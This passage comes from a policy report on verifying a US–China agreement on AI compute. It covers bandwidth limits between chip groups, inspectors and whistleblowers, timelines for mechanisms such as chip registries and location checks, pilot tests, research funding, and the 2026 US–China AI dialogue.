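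Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a slow link to the outside. They could check this with visits, cameras and special network equipment, without seeing any code.

The bandwidth limit works because training sends much more data between chips than a chatbot sends as text. Suppose each group of 128 chips has an outside link that carries 100 megabits per second. If a group produced 200,000 tokens of text per second at four bytes each, the text would use only 6.4 megabits per second. Sending one full update of a model with 400 billion parameters over the link would take about 18 hours. A single group could train on its own, but at 40% utilisation it would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

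Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that developers may learn to train with less communication. The limit on communication could also hurt permitted services, because images and video need far more capacity than text.

### Staff and inspectors

A large AI project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With a carefully chosen team of 20, it would be 18%. AI systems that write most of the code could make small teams more practical.

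A whistleblower programme inside China would need the government's permission, and a state determined to cheat could punish anyone who used it. The RAND researchers propose regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that inspectors would notice if an employee had been silenced. They would keep the questions narrow to protect trade secrets. The meetings would probably work better in a large commercial laboratory than at a secret military site.

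Each country could inspect the other's data centres under escort, as in nuclear arms control. An international body might seem less likely to spy, but it would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a large state. As a compromise, the RAND researchers suggest that a national inspection office hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews.

Belfield would have inspections carried out by an International AI Agency, which would grow out of cooperation between allied governments and a series of AI summits. Countries without its approval could not import the best chips. That would give many governments a strong reason to join, but China might well see the agency as another form of American export control.

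### How soon it could work

Scher and Thiergart published their catalogue in November 2024 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. It has 37 entries, many with estimates of how long they would take to put into practice.

| Mechanism | Estimated time |
| --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who identify and count chips | Under 1 year |
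| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | Under 2 years |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years |
| Location checks by signal delay | 2–4 years |
| Secure processor added beside existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, plus about 1 year to produce and install |
| New AI chips with stronger security | At least 2 years, plus more than a year to replace most older chips |

The estimates assume strong political support. The added processors could have been in place between late 2026 and late 2027 if work on them had started when the catalogue appeared. No US–China agreement has started that work, so it would still take the estimated two to three years.

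Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Where the technology is not ready, countries would rely on more access instead, such as inspectors and cameras in every large data centre. The RAND researchers also think states could start quickly with whistleblowers and interviews, but they say it is unclear how effective either would be, whereas Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective. The RAND researchers give no date for the technical layers and expect cheats to be able to get round them until research has advanced substantially.

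Estimates of when location checks could be ready differ mainly because they assume different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald think the checks could be ready within about a year, and their scheme has to work against brokers and shell companies as well as states. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years because they assume a government will try to extract the chips' keys. A system could therefore be ready for American export control long before it was good enough for a treaty with China.

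Getting governments to admit inspectors may take longer than either. Scher and Thiergart imagine a worldwide response as strong as America's after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Belfield, who starts from existing institutions, thinks building new ones could take years or decades. If governments refuse to admit inspectors, even a registry that engineers could build in a few months will not be credible.

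### What exists in 2026

Researchers have tested parts of such a system. The UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which they used confidential computing to test a model without exposing its secrets. Other developers have released a limited tool that lets a chip certify how it produced a model. The location prototype on H100s, the fingerprints of 24 H200s and the small repeated training runs described earlier also tested parts of such a system.

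None of these tests used a device that rival governments had vetted together. Most also involved cooperative owners, but the TEE.fail attack showed that an owner with physical access can easily defeat some of the underlying technology.

Research funding has also been limited. In early 2025, the RAND researchers found that little or no work was being done on most of the technical problems they had listed. They identified $4.1 million in grants for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees in 2024, about the price of 137 H100s, and expected another $2–10 million for related research. They recommend building prototypes and having expert attackers try to break them before starting mass production.

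### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began a new dialogue on AI in September 2026, but its published agenda does not include compute verification. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue that month, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also expected them to share good practice on testing models before release and keeping humans in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He did not list tracking chips or measuring computing work among the topics.

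Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In its account, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump said the same day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BIS's restrictions on remote access also took effect that day.

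The dispute over chips has derailed such talks before. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the danger of losing control of AI, but the Chinese delegation soon turned to export controls, according to participants cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as "a trap". Beijing would probably see a proposal to locate Chinese chips the same way unless it also covered American ones.

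The incident channel could still create some of what verification needs. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need a common threshold for warning each other, and probably dedicated technical staff. Those staff could test a jointly inspected power meter in one data centre in each country, which would require much less trust than a treaty.
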